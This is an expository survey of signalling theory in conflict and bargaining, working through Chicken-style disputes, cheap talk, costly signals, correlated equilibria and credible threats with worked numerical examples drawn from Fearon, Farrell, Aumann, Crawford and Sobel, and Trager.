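# Reading an opponent's signals of intent in conflict and bargaining

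## The decision to fight or concede, and what a signal can add

In the study of conflict and bargaining, signalling theory is about how the parties to a dispute show one another what they will do if it comes to a fight, and how far each should believe what it sees. Economists, political scientists and biologists work on it, and the disputes they study include wars, lawsuits, strikes, price wars and contests between animals. A *signal* is anything one party says or does, before the decision to fight or concede, that another party can observe and use to judge what the first party will do. Examples include an ambassador's warning and a naval exercise.

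Suppose two states claim the same fishing ground, and each can send its navy or stay at home. Each would rather have the whole ground than share it, but would rather let the other have it than meet the other's navy at sea. Game theorists call a dispute with this ranking of outcomes Chicken. A *clash*, in which both parties fight, is the worst outcome for both. Each state's best choice is the opposite of its rival's, so each has good reason to look for signs of what the other intends.

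### Why a costly fight is a puzzle

Clashes are hard to explain when both sides know what they are doing. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates the difficulty with two parties dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or they can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

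More generally, suppose that side A wins a war with probability $p$, and that war costs the two sides $c_A$ and $c_B$, measured as fractions of the prize. Both sides then do better under any division that gives A a share between $p - c_A$ and $p + c_B$, a range of width $c_A + c_B$, than they would by fighting. The loser could have made the same concessions before the war and kept its army. Fearon needs three fairly weak assumptions for this result: there is some true probability of victory, neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and the prize is divisible.

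Economists faced the same puzzle with strikes. Sanchez-Pages's *Bargaining and Conflict with Incomplete Information* recounts that in 1932 John Hicks blamed costly delays in wage negotiations on mistakes and irrational behaviour. At about the same time, the sociologist E. T. Hiller argued that unions and employers could estimate their relative strength only by fighting. Hiller's argument has held up better. It is an early version of the private information explanation, one of three that theorists now usually give, along with inability to commit and failure to coordinate.

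A state knows more than its rival does about its own forces and how badly it wants the fishing ground. This private information would do little harm if states could share it, but Fearon argues that they can't do so reliably because each side gains by exaggerating. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but the German secretary of state had already written to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Hidden strength causes the same problem as hidden determination. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they were almost certain to defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate by describing its army, because Russia had no reason to believe the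 description, and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined it.

Optimism of this sort can leave no settlement that both sides would accept. If both parties dividing the $100 feel sure of winning, each values war at $80 and no split will satisfy them. Sanchez-Pages gives the general condition that agreement is impossible once the two sides' estimates of one side's chance of winning differ by more than $(1-\theta)/\theta$, where $\theta$ is the fraction of the prize that survives a fight. If a fight destroys a fifth of the prize, the limit is 25 percentage points, so a party that puts its own chance of winning at 70 per cent cannot settle with a rival that puts that same chance at 40 per cent.

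Inability to commit can cause a war even when neither side hides anything. Fearon's main case is a declining state that faces a rising one. The rising state is willing to promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong, so the declining state may do better to attack now. Prizes that cannot be divided can lead to the same problem. Clifton's essay on artificial general intelligences, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, gives the example of two countries that could draw lots for a holy site. The loser would have no reason to hand over the site unless an earlier commitment bound it to do so.

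Failure to coordinate is the disputed item on the list. In Clifton's example, a game of Chicken, both players dare because each thinks the other is likely enough to swerve. Both are rational and understand the stakes, but they have guessed wrong about each other's plans. Fearon did not include coordination failure among his mechanisms; his third candidate, which he found less compelling than the others, was the indivisible prize. He thought it farfetched that two states would miss a good outcome if coordination were really their only problem. But he was writing about the stag hunt, where both sides like the same outcome best. In Chicken, each side's favourite outcome leaves the other with nothing, so they disagree about which outcome to coordinate on, and Fearon's doubt seems to carry much less weight.

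### The simultaneous form

An invented example, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic, helps make this precise.

The fishing ground is worth 4 to an *ordinary* party, meaning one that prefers conceding to a clash. Each side wins half of all clashes, and a clash reduces each side's payoff by 4 whoever wins, so the average payoff from a clash is ½ × 4 − 4 = −2 for each. If one party fights and the other concedes, the first gets 4 and the second gets 0. If both concede, they share the ground and get 2 each. They choose at the same time, and both know these figures. The table gives one party's payoffs.

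| | The other fights | The other concedes |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | −2 | 4 |
| **Concede** | 0 | 2 |

Let $p$ be the chance that the other side fights. Fighting is worth $-2p + 4(1-p) = 4 - 6p$ on average, and conceding is worth $2(1-p) = 2 - 2p$. Fighting is better when $4 - 6p > 2 - 2p$, which simplifies to $p < 1/2$, and conceding is better when $p > 1/2$.

A *Nash equilibrium*, or equilibrium for short, is a set of plans, one for each party, such that no party could do better by changing its own plan while the others keep theirs. The example has three equilibria. In two of them, one side fights and the other concedes, and each side prefers the one in which it fights. In the third, called the *mixed equilibrium*, each side fights half the time, which leaves the other indifferent between fighting and conceding. The mixed equilibrium is the natural one to expect when nothing marks out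 either side as the one that should give way. A clash then happens with probability ½ × ½ = ¼, and each side gets 1 on average.

Each party would have got 2 if both had conceded. Clashes account for the whole shortfall, since a one-in-four chance of a clash that costs the pair 8 loses them 2 between them on average. But both conceding is not an equilibrium, because a party that is sure its rival will stay at home gets 4 by sailing and only 2 by sharing. The commitment problem therefore arises here too, even though both parties know the stakes.

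A signal could help a lot. Suppose that one side could see the other's decision in advance, and that the other still fought half the time. The side with foresight would concede whenever the other was going to fight and fight whenever the other was going to concede, averaging ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. Clashes would disappear, and the other side's average would also rise to 2. But the other side might well change its behavior, since a party that knows its plans are visible can plan to fight.

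The rule would also mislead in other kinds of dispute, such as a security dilemma, in which both sides like peace best but fear attack. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) models this case. Mutual peace is worth 1 to each party and mutual conflict 0. If only one party attacks, it gains $g$, which is less than 1, and the peaceful party loses $\ell$. A party should then keep the peace only if it thinks the other will do so with probability at least $\ell/(1+\ell-g)$, or two thirds when $\ell$ is 1 and $g$ is ½. Evidence that the other side will fight is therefore a reason to fight in this game, whereas over the fishing ground it is a reason to stay at home.

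### The threat form

In many disputes, one side already holds the prize and does not know how much the other side wants it. In a second version of the example, a *holder* has the fishing ground and a *challenger* may threaten to take it. If the challenger makes the threat, the holder resists or yields. If the holder resists, the challenger fights or backs down.

*Resolve* is how willing a party is to fight rather than concede, given what it stands to gain and lose. Four in five challengers are ordinary. The rest are *resolute*, meaning that they prefer a clash to conceding. A resolute challenger values the ground at 10, so a clash is worth ½ × 10 − 4 = 1 to it. Only the challenger knows which kind it is. Such private characteristics make up a party's *type*, a device that Sanchez-Pages traces to the economist John Harsanyi in the 1960s.

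| Outcome | Holder | Ordinary challenger | Resolute challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat, or the challenger backs down | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The holder yields | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Clash | −2 | −2 | 1 |

The game is easiest to solve from the end, starting with the challenger's choice after the holder resists. An ordinary challenger backs down, because it gets 0 by backing down and −2 by fighting. A resolute one fights, because fighting gives it 1 instead of 0. A threat from an ordinary challenger is therefore a *bluff*, a threat its maker would abandon if the other side resisted. Let $r$ be the chance that the challenger is resolute. The holder's expected value from resisting is $-2r + 4(1-r) = 4 - 6r$, and yielding gives it 0, so it should yield only if $r$ is greater than 2/3.

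That threshold is more demanding than the one half of the simultaneous form, because a holder that yields gets nothing, while a party that conceded in the simultaneous form could still hope to share the ground. At the starting chance of one in five, resisting is clearly better than yielding, since it is worth 4 − 1.2 = 2.8. The threat form leaves out the compromises at the centre of Fearon's puzzle, because the holder must either keep or lose all of the ground.

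Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) use much the same structure in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*. A challenger wants an object that a defender holds, but here it is the defender's resolve that is hidden, and the defender signals before any challenge comes. They start from a problem that applies to either side, which is that a state that would back down has the same incentive to declare that it will fight as a state that really would.

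### What a threat does to a belief

The holder begins with a belief of 1/5 that it faces a resolute challenger. How far a threat should move that belief depends on who makes threats. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

$$P(\text{resolute} \mid \text{threat}) = \frac{P(\text{resolute}) \times P(\text{threat} \mid \text{resolute})}{P(\text{threat})}$$

The vertical bar means "given". Counting makes the rule easier to see. Suppose that every resolute challenger threatens, and that one in four ordinary challengers bluffs by threatening. The one-in-four figure is assumed, since the number of worthwhile bluffs depends on what a challenger stands to lose by threatening. Out of 100 challengers, the 20 resolute ones make 20 threats, and the 80 ordinary ones also make 20. Half of the 40 threats are therefore genuine, so a holder who receives one should raise its belief that the challenger is resolute from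 1/5 to 1/2.

The holder should also go on resisting, because one half is still below 2/3 and resisting is worth 4 − 3 = 1, against 0 for yielding. The threat was informative but did not change the decision. A signal is worth something to the reader only if it can move the reader's belief past the threshold at which the best choice changes, and even then the gain may be modest. If every challenger threatened and the holder could recognise each one's type, it would yield to the resolute fifth and resist the rest, for an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, compared with 2.8 from resisting everybody. The resolute challenger has far more to gain from being recognised, since it gets 10 if the holder believes it and 1 if the holder does not.

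A threat would make the holder certain that the challenger was resolute if only resolute challengers threatened, and would leave the holder's belief at 1/5 if every challenger did. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, defines a *separating equilibrium* as one in which different types send different signals, so the receiver learns the type completely, and a *pooling equilibrium* as one in which all types send the same signal, so the receiver learns nothing. The case with one bluffer in four lies between these extremes. In any equilibrium, each type's signal must be the best one for it to send, given how the receiver will respond, and the receiver's beliefs must match what the types actually do. A pattern in which only the resolute threaten will therefore not last if ordinary challengers can profit by copying them.

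### Free words, costly acts, and what they are about

Whether a sender gains by copying a signal depends largely on what he must give up to send it. *Cheap talk* is a message that the sender gives up nothing to send, that binds nobody and that nobody can check. It can still be informative, as Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk*, the standard introduction. For example, a job applicant who would be miserable in a post beyond her ability has no reason to lie about her ability, so the employer can believe her. But cheap talk always allows a *babbling equilibrium*, in which messages carry no information and the listener ignores them. The speaker then has no reason to make the messages informative, and the listener has no reason to start listening.

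A *costly signal* is one whose cost makes it less attractive to those who would be bluffing. The classic example, which Sobel takes from the economist Michael Spence, is a degree, which can identify able workers if they find it easier to earn than others do, even when it teaches nothing useful on the job. States can show resolve by paying for exercises and deployments, a cost they cannot recover whatever happens next. A leader can also stake a reputation on a threat, which costs the leader only if they back down. Sawada and colleagues call the first of these burning money and the second burning bridges; the older terms, which Fearon also uses, are *sinking costs* and *tying hands*. An *audience cost* is the penalty a leader suffers at home or abroad for abandoning a threat. A holder follows a *conditional rule* when it decides in advance how it will answer each possible signal, for instance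 by resisting a bare threat and yielding to a mobilisation.

Signals also differ in what they are about. In the threat form, the holder wants to know the challenger's type, which is fixed before anyone speaks. In the simultaneous form, both sides already know the stakes, and each has only the other's plan left to learn. Farrell and Rabin show why a careful listener treats claims about types and claims about plans differently. For a claim about type, the listener asks whether the speaker would want it believed if it were true, and whether the speaker would also want it believed if it were false. Plans can change after the message, so for a claim about a plan the listener also asks whether the speaker will still want to carry it out once the speaker thinks the listener believes it. A promise to stay at home and share the fishing ground fails this test, since a state that has persuaded its rival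 to stay at home does better by sailing.

The same words can state a plan or give evidence about the sender's type. "We will fight" sounds like a plan, and between two ordinary states with no secrets it can only be one. But when the challenger's type is unknown, the holder already knows what each type would do if resisted, so it treats the statement as evidence of which type it faces.

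## Theory: announcing what one will do when both sides know the stakes

When two sides are unsure only of each other's plans, the obvious remedy is for them to say what they will do. Whether this helps depends heavily on whether a side that gives way would prefer the other to fight or to give way too.

### Taking announcements at their word

The standard model comes from Farrell's *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (1987). Two firms are each deciding whether to enter a market that has room for only one. Game theorists call payoffs of this kind the battle of the sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. Entering the market corresponds to fighting, and staying out corresponds to conceding. *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* (Ellingsen and Östling, 2009) illustrates the model with example payoffs. If one firm fights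 and the other concedes, the fighter gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both do the same, both get 0.

Without talk, the firms play the mixed equilibrium. Let $p$ be the chance that the other firm fights. The expected payoff is $3(1-p)$ from fighting and $p$ from conceding, and these are equal when $p = 3/4$. The firms then make opposite choices 2 × ¾ × ¼ = 37.5 per cent of the time, and each averages 0.75, which is less than the 1 that even the conceding firm gets when they coordinate.

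Farrell adds a round of talk before the decision, in which both firms simultaneously announce "fight" or "concede". If one says "fight" and the other says "concede", each does what it said. If both say the same thing, they ignore the announcements and play the mixed equilibrium as before. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, explains that these rules assume the firms share a language, so announcements have a literal meaning, and believe the announcements when the two together describe an equilibrium. The rules also assume that nothing else distinguishes the firms, so they return to the mixed equilibrium when their announcements match.

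Suppose that the other firm announces a fight with probability $q$. Announcing a fight then leads to 0.75 with probability $q$ and 3 otherwise, while announcing concession leads to 1 with probability $q$ and 0.75 otherwise. A firm is willing to mix between the two announcements only if they are worth the same:

$$0.75q + 3(1-q) = q + 0.75(1-q)$$

This gives $q = 0.9$. The announcements are compatible 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent of the time. In the other 82 per cent, the firms still have a 37.5 per cent chance of coordinating by luck, so the overall rate is 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.375 = 48.75 per cent. Each firm's average rises from 0.75 to 0.975.

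That is a decent gain from non-binding messages. But each firm asks for its favourite outcome nine times in ten, because giving way to a firm that insists is worth only 0.25 more than failing to agree.

More rounds of talk add very little. If the firms have a second round, each can still expect 0.975 on average after a failed first round, so they announce a fight in the first round even more often, with probability 0.988. Each firm's average payoff rises to 0.9997. It never exceeds 1, however many rounds they have. A payoff of 1 corresponds to coordinating half the time, whereas perfect coordination would give each firm 2. Farrell and Rabin cite a result of Rabin's that explains why the average cannot settle below 1. With enough rounds of talk, each side can expect at least what it would get in the other side's favourite equilibrium, since it can always give up and tell the other to choose.

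Farrell concludes that talk cannot produce complete coordination if there is even a small conflict of interest. But the shortfall is smaller when the conflict is smaller. With payoffs of 1.1 and 1 instead of 3 and 1, the same calculation gives a limit of about 95 per cent.

### Why the same rules fail over the fishing ground

The two states in the fishing dispute can follow the same rules, falling back on the mixed equilibrium, which is worth 1 to each. The table shows what one party can expect after each pair of announcements in each game.

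| One party announces | Market: other says "fight" | Market: other says "concede" | Fishing: other says "fight" | Fishing: other says "concede" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"Fight"** | 0.75 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| **"Concede"** | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |

In the market game, the best reply to "fight" is "concede". In the fishing ground game, a state gets 0 or 1 if it announces concession and 1 or 4 if it announces a fight, so announcing a fight is better whatever the other state announces. Because both states always announce a fight, neither learns anything, and they clash a quarter of the time, as they did without announcements.

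The difference lies in how bad it is to give way. Write $s$ for what a party gets by conceding to a fighter, $m$ for what it gets when both concede, and $v$ for its payoff in the mixed equilibrium. A party will announce concession only if $s$ is greater than $v$, since otherwise it would rather fail to agree. But conceding is one of the two actions that a party is indifferent between in the mixed equilibrium, so

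$$v = ps + (1-p)m$$

and $v$ lies somewhere between $s$ and $m$. The condition $s > v$ therefore amounts to $s > m$. Announcements help only if a party that concedes would rather the other side fought than conceded too. In the market game $s$ is 1 and $m$ is 0. Over the fishing ground $s$ is 0 and $m$ is 2, and in any game of Chicken a party would rather share than give way alone, so the announcements always fail there.

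Rasmusen (2001), in *Notes on Item 30*, identifies this condition as the crucial assumption of Farrell's model, and a special one. Ordinarily, a firm that stays out of a market earns nothing there whatever its rival does. The assumption makes sense if the firms also compete in another market and entering this one raises the rival's costs there. Without a side benefit like this, the model gives no reason to expect free announcements to settle who gets the market.

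### Wanting to be believed whatever one plans

The game theorist Robert Aumann raises a different objection to announcements in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). His example is a stag hunt, where talk ought to work easily. In Farrell and Rabin's retelling, Artemis and Calliope get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the other gets 8.

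Suppose Artemis says she will hunt stag. If she thinks Calliope believes her, she does best by keeping her word, so by Farrell's reasoning Calliope should believe her. But Artemis wants to be believed even if she plans to hunt rabbits, because she then gets 8 if Calliope hunts stag and only 7 if Calliope hunts rabbits too. She would make the same announcement whatever her plan, so an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do" (Aumann, quoted in Charness 1998).

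Artemis may ask for the stag hunt and then not join it, because hunting stag is the better choice only if she thinks Calliope will do so with probability above 7/8. Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, describe a speaker who expects the listener to ignore the message and play safe, but thinks there is some chance that the listener will believe it. This speaker's best plan is to say "stag" and hunt rabbits.

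Theorists now treat the careful listener's questions about a plan as two tests. An announcement is *self-committing* if it is worth carrying out once believed, and *self-signalling* if it is worth having believed only when true. Baliga and Morris make both precise. Let $u(a, b)$ be the speaker's payoff when the speaker does $a$ and the listener does $b$, and let $b^*(a)$ be the listener's best reply to $a$. An action $a$ is self-committing if

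$$u(a, b^*(a)) > u(a', b^*(a)) \quad \text{for every other action } a'$$

and a game is self-signalling for the speaker if, for every action $a$,

$$u(a, b^*(a)) > u(a, b) \quad \text{for every other reply } b$$

In other words, whatever the speaker is really going to do, the speaker wants the listener to respond to the truth.

"We will fight" is self-committing over the fishing ground, because a state whose rival stays at home gets 4 by sailing and only 2 by staying at home. But it isn't self-signalling, because a state that secretly plans to stay at home also wants its rival to expect a fight. That state gets 2 if its rival stays at home and 0 if its rival sails. In the market game, a firm that plans to stay out wants its rival to enter, so it has no reason to mislead its rival. The comparison between $s$ and $m$ therefore decides both questions. In disputes with these two actions, Aumann's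 objection applies in exactly the cases where Farrell's rules fail.

Baliga and Morris call the underlying feature a positive spillover, meaning that each side gains when the other takes a particular action, regardless of what that side does itself. In a dispute over a prize, that action is usually conceding. They also prove that this feature can block communication completely when the speaker has private information.

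For games like the stag hunt, Farrell and Rabin thought the objection had merit but suspected that talk would still help a good deal. Laboratory experiments have mostly supported their view, so theorists have to explain why talk helps.

### Listeners who think only a few steps ahead

Ellingsen and Östling answer Aumann by dropping the assumption that each player correctly foresees what the other will do. They suppose instead that people reason to a limited depth. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player responds as well as possible to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player responds to a level-1 opponent, and so on. Level-0 players may exist only in the minds of level-1 players. Their results also depend heavily on the assumption that a player who has nothing to gain by lying tells the truth.

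In a stag hunt without communication, a level-1 player expects her partner, Calliope or Artemis, to choose at random. Hunting stag is then worth 4.5 on average and hunting rabbits 7.5, so she hunts rabbits. A level-2 player expects this and also hunts rabbits, as do players at every higher level.

When one player can announce her plan, a level-0 speaker doesn't know how her words affect the listener, so she has no reason to lie, and a level-1 listener believes her. A level-1 speaker expects the listener to act at random, so she hunts rabbits and says so. A level-2 speaker knows that a level-1 listener will believe her, so she announces that she will hunt stag and does. A level-2 listener expects to hear "rabbits", but if she hears "stag", she assumes the speaker is an honest level-0 player and hunts stag too. Any two players who both think at least two steps ahead therefore catch the stag,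 even though the announcement fails the self-signalling test.

In the market game and in Chicken, the two sides also coordinate when only one of them can speak. A speaker who thinks at least two steps ahead announces that it will fight and does so, and the listener gives way. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) likewise found in the laboratory that one-way talk was the most effective kind. But one-way talk favors whichever side gets to speak, and two states that both want the fishing ground will presumably both want to speak.

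When both players can speak, deeper reasoning doesn't reliably lead them to one outcome, whereas in the stag hunt it does. A level-2 player assumes that the opponent is listening, so it announces that it will fight and then fights regardless of what the opponent announces. Two level-2 players therefore end up fighting each other. A level-3 player expects to face a level-2 opponent and concedes, so two level-3 players both concede.

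Talk can even make the players worse off on average. Suppose that each player gets 2.5 when both concede and that the other payoffs are as before, with 3 for a fighter whose opponent concedes, 1 for the conceder, and 0 each for a clash. Without talk, level-1 and level-3 players concede and level-2 players fight. If fewer than a third of the players are level 2, mutual concession is common enough to keep the average payoff above 2. One-way talk replaces these cautious compromises with outcomes in which one side gets 3 and the other gets 1, for an average of exactly 2.

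This reply to Aumann is only as convincing as the assumption that players have a small preference for honesty. Ellingsen and Östling acknowledge that talk has no effect in their model without it. They point to experiments in which many people give up money to avoid lying. The assumption seems reasonable for people facing an unfamiliar game, the case they set out to explain, but it is a weaker basis for predicting what two experienced foreign ministries will do.

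### A coin that neither side can bias

Parties can also use free messages without saying anything about their plans. Farrell and Rabin mention a method that works equally well for the fishing ground. Each state says "odd" or "even" at the same moment. If the words match, only state A sails; if they differ, only state B does.

As long as B picks its word at random, A has an even chance of winning whichever word A says, and the same is true with the roles reversed. The two messages together act as a coin that neither side can bias. Once the messages are sent, both sides want to abide by the result, because the loser gets 0 by staying at home and −2 by sailing against a rival it expects to meet. The states never clash, and each averages ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, compared with 1 when they send no messages. No method could give the pair a higher average total, because no outcome gives them more than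 4 between them.

Neither credibility test applies here, because a state that says "odd" doesn't yet know whether it will sail and so has no plan to reveal or misrepresent. The messages must be simultaneous, because a state that heard its rival's message first could pick the winning reply.

The states must also agree beforehand which of them wins on a match. If they cannot, they could play rock, paper, scissors and repeat after a tie, and with enough rounds their average would come as close to 2 as they liked. This suggests that Farrell's announcements achieve only a limited amount because he lets the parties talk only about who intends to fight. Free messages about other things can do much more.

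But Farrell and Rabin doubt that people would do this. They think each side would more likely argue for the outcome it prefers. A state that expects to win the argument has little reason to accept an even chance.

### Private advice from a mediator

The coin is the simplest case of a *correlated equilibrium*, as defined in Aumann (1987), *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*. Chance picks a combination of actions, and each player hears only its own part, as a suggestion. A mediator, for example, could draw the combination and tell each player its part privately. The suggestions form an equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey.

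Private advice from a mediator can raise both players' average payoffs. In Aumann's example, a game of Chicken, each player gets 6 if both concede and 0 if both fight. If only one fights, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. Each player averages 4⅔ in the mixed equilibrium. Suppose instead that a mediator chooses with equal probability among three combinations (both concede, only the first player fights, or only the second player fights) and tells each player only their own part. Each player then averages (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5.

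Both players want to obey. A player told to fight knows that the other has been told to concede, so fighting earns 7 and conceding earns 6. A player told to concede knows only that the other is equally likely to have been told to fight or to concede. Conceding is then worth ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 4, and fighting is worth ½ × 7 + ½ × 0 = 3.5. If this player could overhear the other's advice, the arrangement would fail, because a player who knew that both had been told to concede would fight.

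A shared coin does badly in this game because it gives each player an average of (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5, less than the mixed equilibrium gives them with no communication. The pair gets 12 in total if both concede but only 9 if one side wins, so a method that always produces a winner rules out the best joint outcome. In the fishing ground dispute, both outcomes are worth 4 to the pair, so the coin loses nothing and a mediator could not improve on it.

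Under Aumann's main theorem, if players start from the same beliefs and each does what is best given its own information, and this is common knowledge, their actions form a correlated equilibrium. The whispering mediator can therefore stand for any related private observations. But two parties who only talk to each other will find it hard to copy a real mediator because, as Farrell and Rabin point out, they have nobody who will listen to each in confidence and pass on only part of what the other has said.

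### Agreements that survive more talk

The loser of a coin toss would like to toss again and can always ask without penalty. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (Heller and Kuzmics, 2022) studies equilibria that hold even when the parties can make such requests. The paper calls an equilibrium communication-proof if, after the parties have exchanged messages, another round of talk could not lead them to a new equilibrium that makes one of them better off and neither worse off.

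On the fishing ground, the result of the coin toss passes this test, because anything that helps the loser hurts the winner. Farrell's fallback fails it, because after both states have announced a fight, each expects 1 from the mixed equilibrium, and both would gain by tossing a coin, which is worth 2 to each. Parties who are free to keep talking should not settle for the mixed equilibrium here, although in Aumann's version of Chicken they would have no reason to replace it with a coin toss.

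Heller and Kuzmics apply the test to a coordination problem in which two players must choose the same option to get anything, and each privately knows which option it prefers and by how much. They find that an equilibrium is communication-proof if and only if the players always coordinate, choose the option they both prefer if there is one, and reveal which option they prefer but not how strongly. When their preferences differ, they can follow a fixed custom or use simultaneous messages to simulate a coin toss.

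Giving way to whoever cares more would be more efficient, but it is not an equilibrium, because everyone would claim to care as much as possible. Messages about which option one prefers are easier to sustain and need very little language. Heller and Kuzmics cite the 1997 American spectrum auctions, in which firms used the last digits of their bids to show which regions they wanted and so avoided competing for the same ones.

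The players all want to coordinate above everything else, so they disagree only about which option to choose. In another version of the model, a few players take the same action whatever the other side does. Only one of the communication-proof equilibria then remains, and which one depends on how common each kind of immovable player is.

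## Theory: free messages about hidden resolve

A coin toss works well for two states that know each other's stakes. It works less well if one of them may be resolute, because a resolute state that lost the toss would rather fight than stay at home. The other state then wants to know whether its opponent is resolute, and the easiest way to find out is to ask.

### Why free threats usually fail

In the threat form of the fishing dispute, one challenger in five is resolute, and the holder should yield only if it believes the chance that the challenger is resolute is above 2/3. Suppose that threats are free and that the holder yields to them with some probability $y > 0$. An ordinary challenger that threatens gets 4 if the holder yields, and otherwise backs down and gets 0, so a threat is worth $4y$ to it on average. Silence is worth 0 to it, so every ordinary challenger threatens. Every resolute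 challenger also threatens, because a threat is worth $10y + (1-y)$ to it.

If everyone threatens, a threat leaves the holder's belief at 1/5. The holder should not yield at that belief, so in equilibrium it always resists.

A threat works only if fewer than one in eight ordinary challengers bluff. If exactly one in eight did, 100 challengers would make 20 genuine threats and 10 bluffs, so 2/3 of the threats would be genuine, which is the share the holder needs in order to yield. But once the holder starts to yield, the other 70 ordinary challengers want to threaten as well.

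Resolute challengers then fight when the holder resists. A fifth of all disputes end in such a fight, which both sides would have avoided if the holder had known the challenger was resolute.

Threats can still carry some information. When the holder resists everybody, a challenger neither gains nor loses by bluffing, so the earlier count, in which one in four ordinary challengers bluffed, is consistent with equilibrium. But those threats did not change the holder's decision. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, calls a free message *influential* only if it makes the target more likely to comply. He proves that free threats are never influential in his model of a crisis if the target has no useful way to prepare for a fight. The proof covers only equilibria in which nobody randomises.

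### How much agreement talk needs

The general principle comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), which studies an informed sender and a receiver who acts on the message. Free messages are informative only to the extent that different types of sender want different responses. Threats over the fishing ground fail because both types of challenger want the holder to yield.

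A version of their best-known example shows how partial agreement leads to partial information. A government is deciding how many troops to send to an ally. Only the ally knows the number that would suit the government best, $t$, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 (in tens of thousands, say). The ally always wants $b$ more than $t$. The government can't believe an exact figure, because the ally would inflate it, but it may be able to believe "few" or "many".

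Suppose that allies with $t$ below some cut-off $a$ say "few". The government then sends the average of what such allies need, $a/2$, and after "many" it sends $(1+a)/2$. An ally exactly at the cut-off must like both responses equally, so the number it wants must lie halfway between them:

$$a + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a}{2} + \frac{1+a}{2}\right), \quad \text{which gives} \quad a = \frac{1}{2} - 2b$$

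If $b$ is 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3. An ally that needs very few troops says "few", because "many" would bring far more than it wants. If $b$ is ¼ or more, no ally is willing to say "few", so talk conveys nothing.

A threat is therefore informative only if the weak sender similarly has a reason to prefer the response that the weak message gets. Such a threat is still cheap talk. Trager explains that a message that leads the receiver to take $100 from the sender is free to send, because the loss comes entirely from the receiver's reaction.

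### Sounding keen

In Farrell and Gibbons's *Cheap Talk Can Matter in Bargaining* (1989), a buyer and a seller talk before they bargain. Each would like to seem indifferent, since the side that seems keen gets a worse price. But if neither side seems keen, they may not bother to bargain.

Some invented figures show how this keeps messages honest. A buyer who says "keen" always gets to bargain, and pays 60. A buyer who says "not keen" finds that the seller walks away half the time, and pays 40 otherwise. If the buyer values the good at $v$, saying "keen" is better when

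$$v - 60 > \tfrac{1}{2}(v - 40)$$

or when $v$ is above 80. A buyer who values the good at 90 gets 30 by admitting it and 25 by feigning indifference. For a buyer who values it at 70, the figures are 10 and 15. The weak party here is the eager one, and what stops it from bluffing is the fear of losing the deal.

However, the result depends on the bargaining itself having several equilibria, as Trager (2013) points out in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*. The messages help determine which equilibrium the parties play. This is a reasonable account of how talk can matter, but it requires the parties to agree on what each pair of messages leads to.

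### Threats that provoke preparations

In the threat form, a bluffer risks nothing because the holder can only resist or yield. Real targets can also look for allies, build arms, mobilise or strike first, and Trager's 2010 paper shows that these options can make a free threat believable.

A small change to the fishing dispute produces the effect. Suppose three in four holders are tough. They value a clash at 1, so they prefer it to yielding, and they would rather strike first than wait for an attack they are sure is coming. The remaining holders are like the original one. If only resolute challengers threaten, every holder believes the threat, so the tough holders strike and the others yield.

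An ordinary challenger that bluffed would then get ¾ × (−2) + ¼ × 4 = −0.5, less than the 0 it gets by keeping quiet. A resolute challenger gets ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 10 = 3.25 by threatening. So only resolute challengers threaten, as the holders assumed. Clashes happen in 15 per cent of disputes instead of 20, because a quarter of the holders now give way to resolute challengers, who would otherwise have fought them. If fewer than two thirds of the holders were tough, ordinary challengers would again gain by bluffing, and threats would no longer be convincing.

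In Trager's own model, a state he calls the deterrer threatens war if the target takes some action. The target decides whether to take the action and whether to prepare for war. Preparation is expensive but improves the target's chance of winning. A target that has prepared may attack even if the deterrer backs down.

He gives a numerical example in which the target initially sees a 14 per cent chance that the deterrer would fight over the issue. The deterrer sees a 34 per cent chance that a threat will lead the target to prepare and attack. This risk keeps the least resolved deterrers quiet, and 46 per cent of deterrers make the threat. A threat raises the target's estimate to 31 per cent, while silence lowers it to zero. Targets comply 66 per cent of the time after a threat and never after silence. Most threats are still bluffs, but they work because fewer deterrers bluff than would if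 bluffing were safe.

The risk has to be moderate. Even the weakest deterrer will try a threat if the target is very likely to give way. If the target is very likely to prepare, the most resolute deterrers have a reason to hide their resolve and catch the target unprepared. Trager illustrates this with Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor, since a warning would probably have led Iraq to mobilise its air defences rather than stop building.

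Between these extremes, deterrers can divide into four groups. The most resolute attack without warning. The next group makes threats it would carry out, the third makes threats it would back down from, and the least resolute say nothing. A warning would have prevented some of the surprise attacks, because the target would have complied if it had known how resolute the deterrer was. Trager calls these wars *diplomatically avoidable*. The most resolute deterrers imitate the least resolute by staying silent, which reverses the usual problem.

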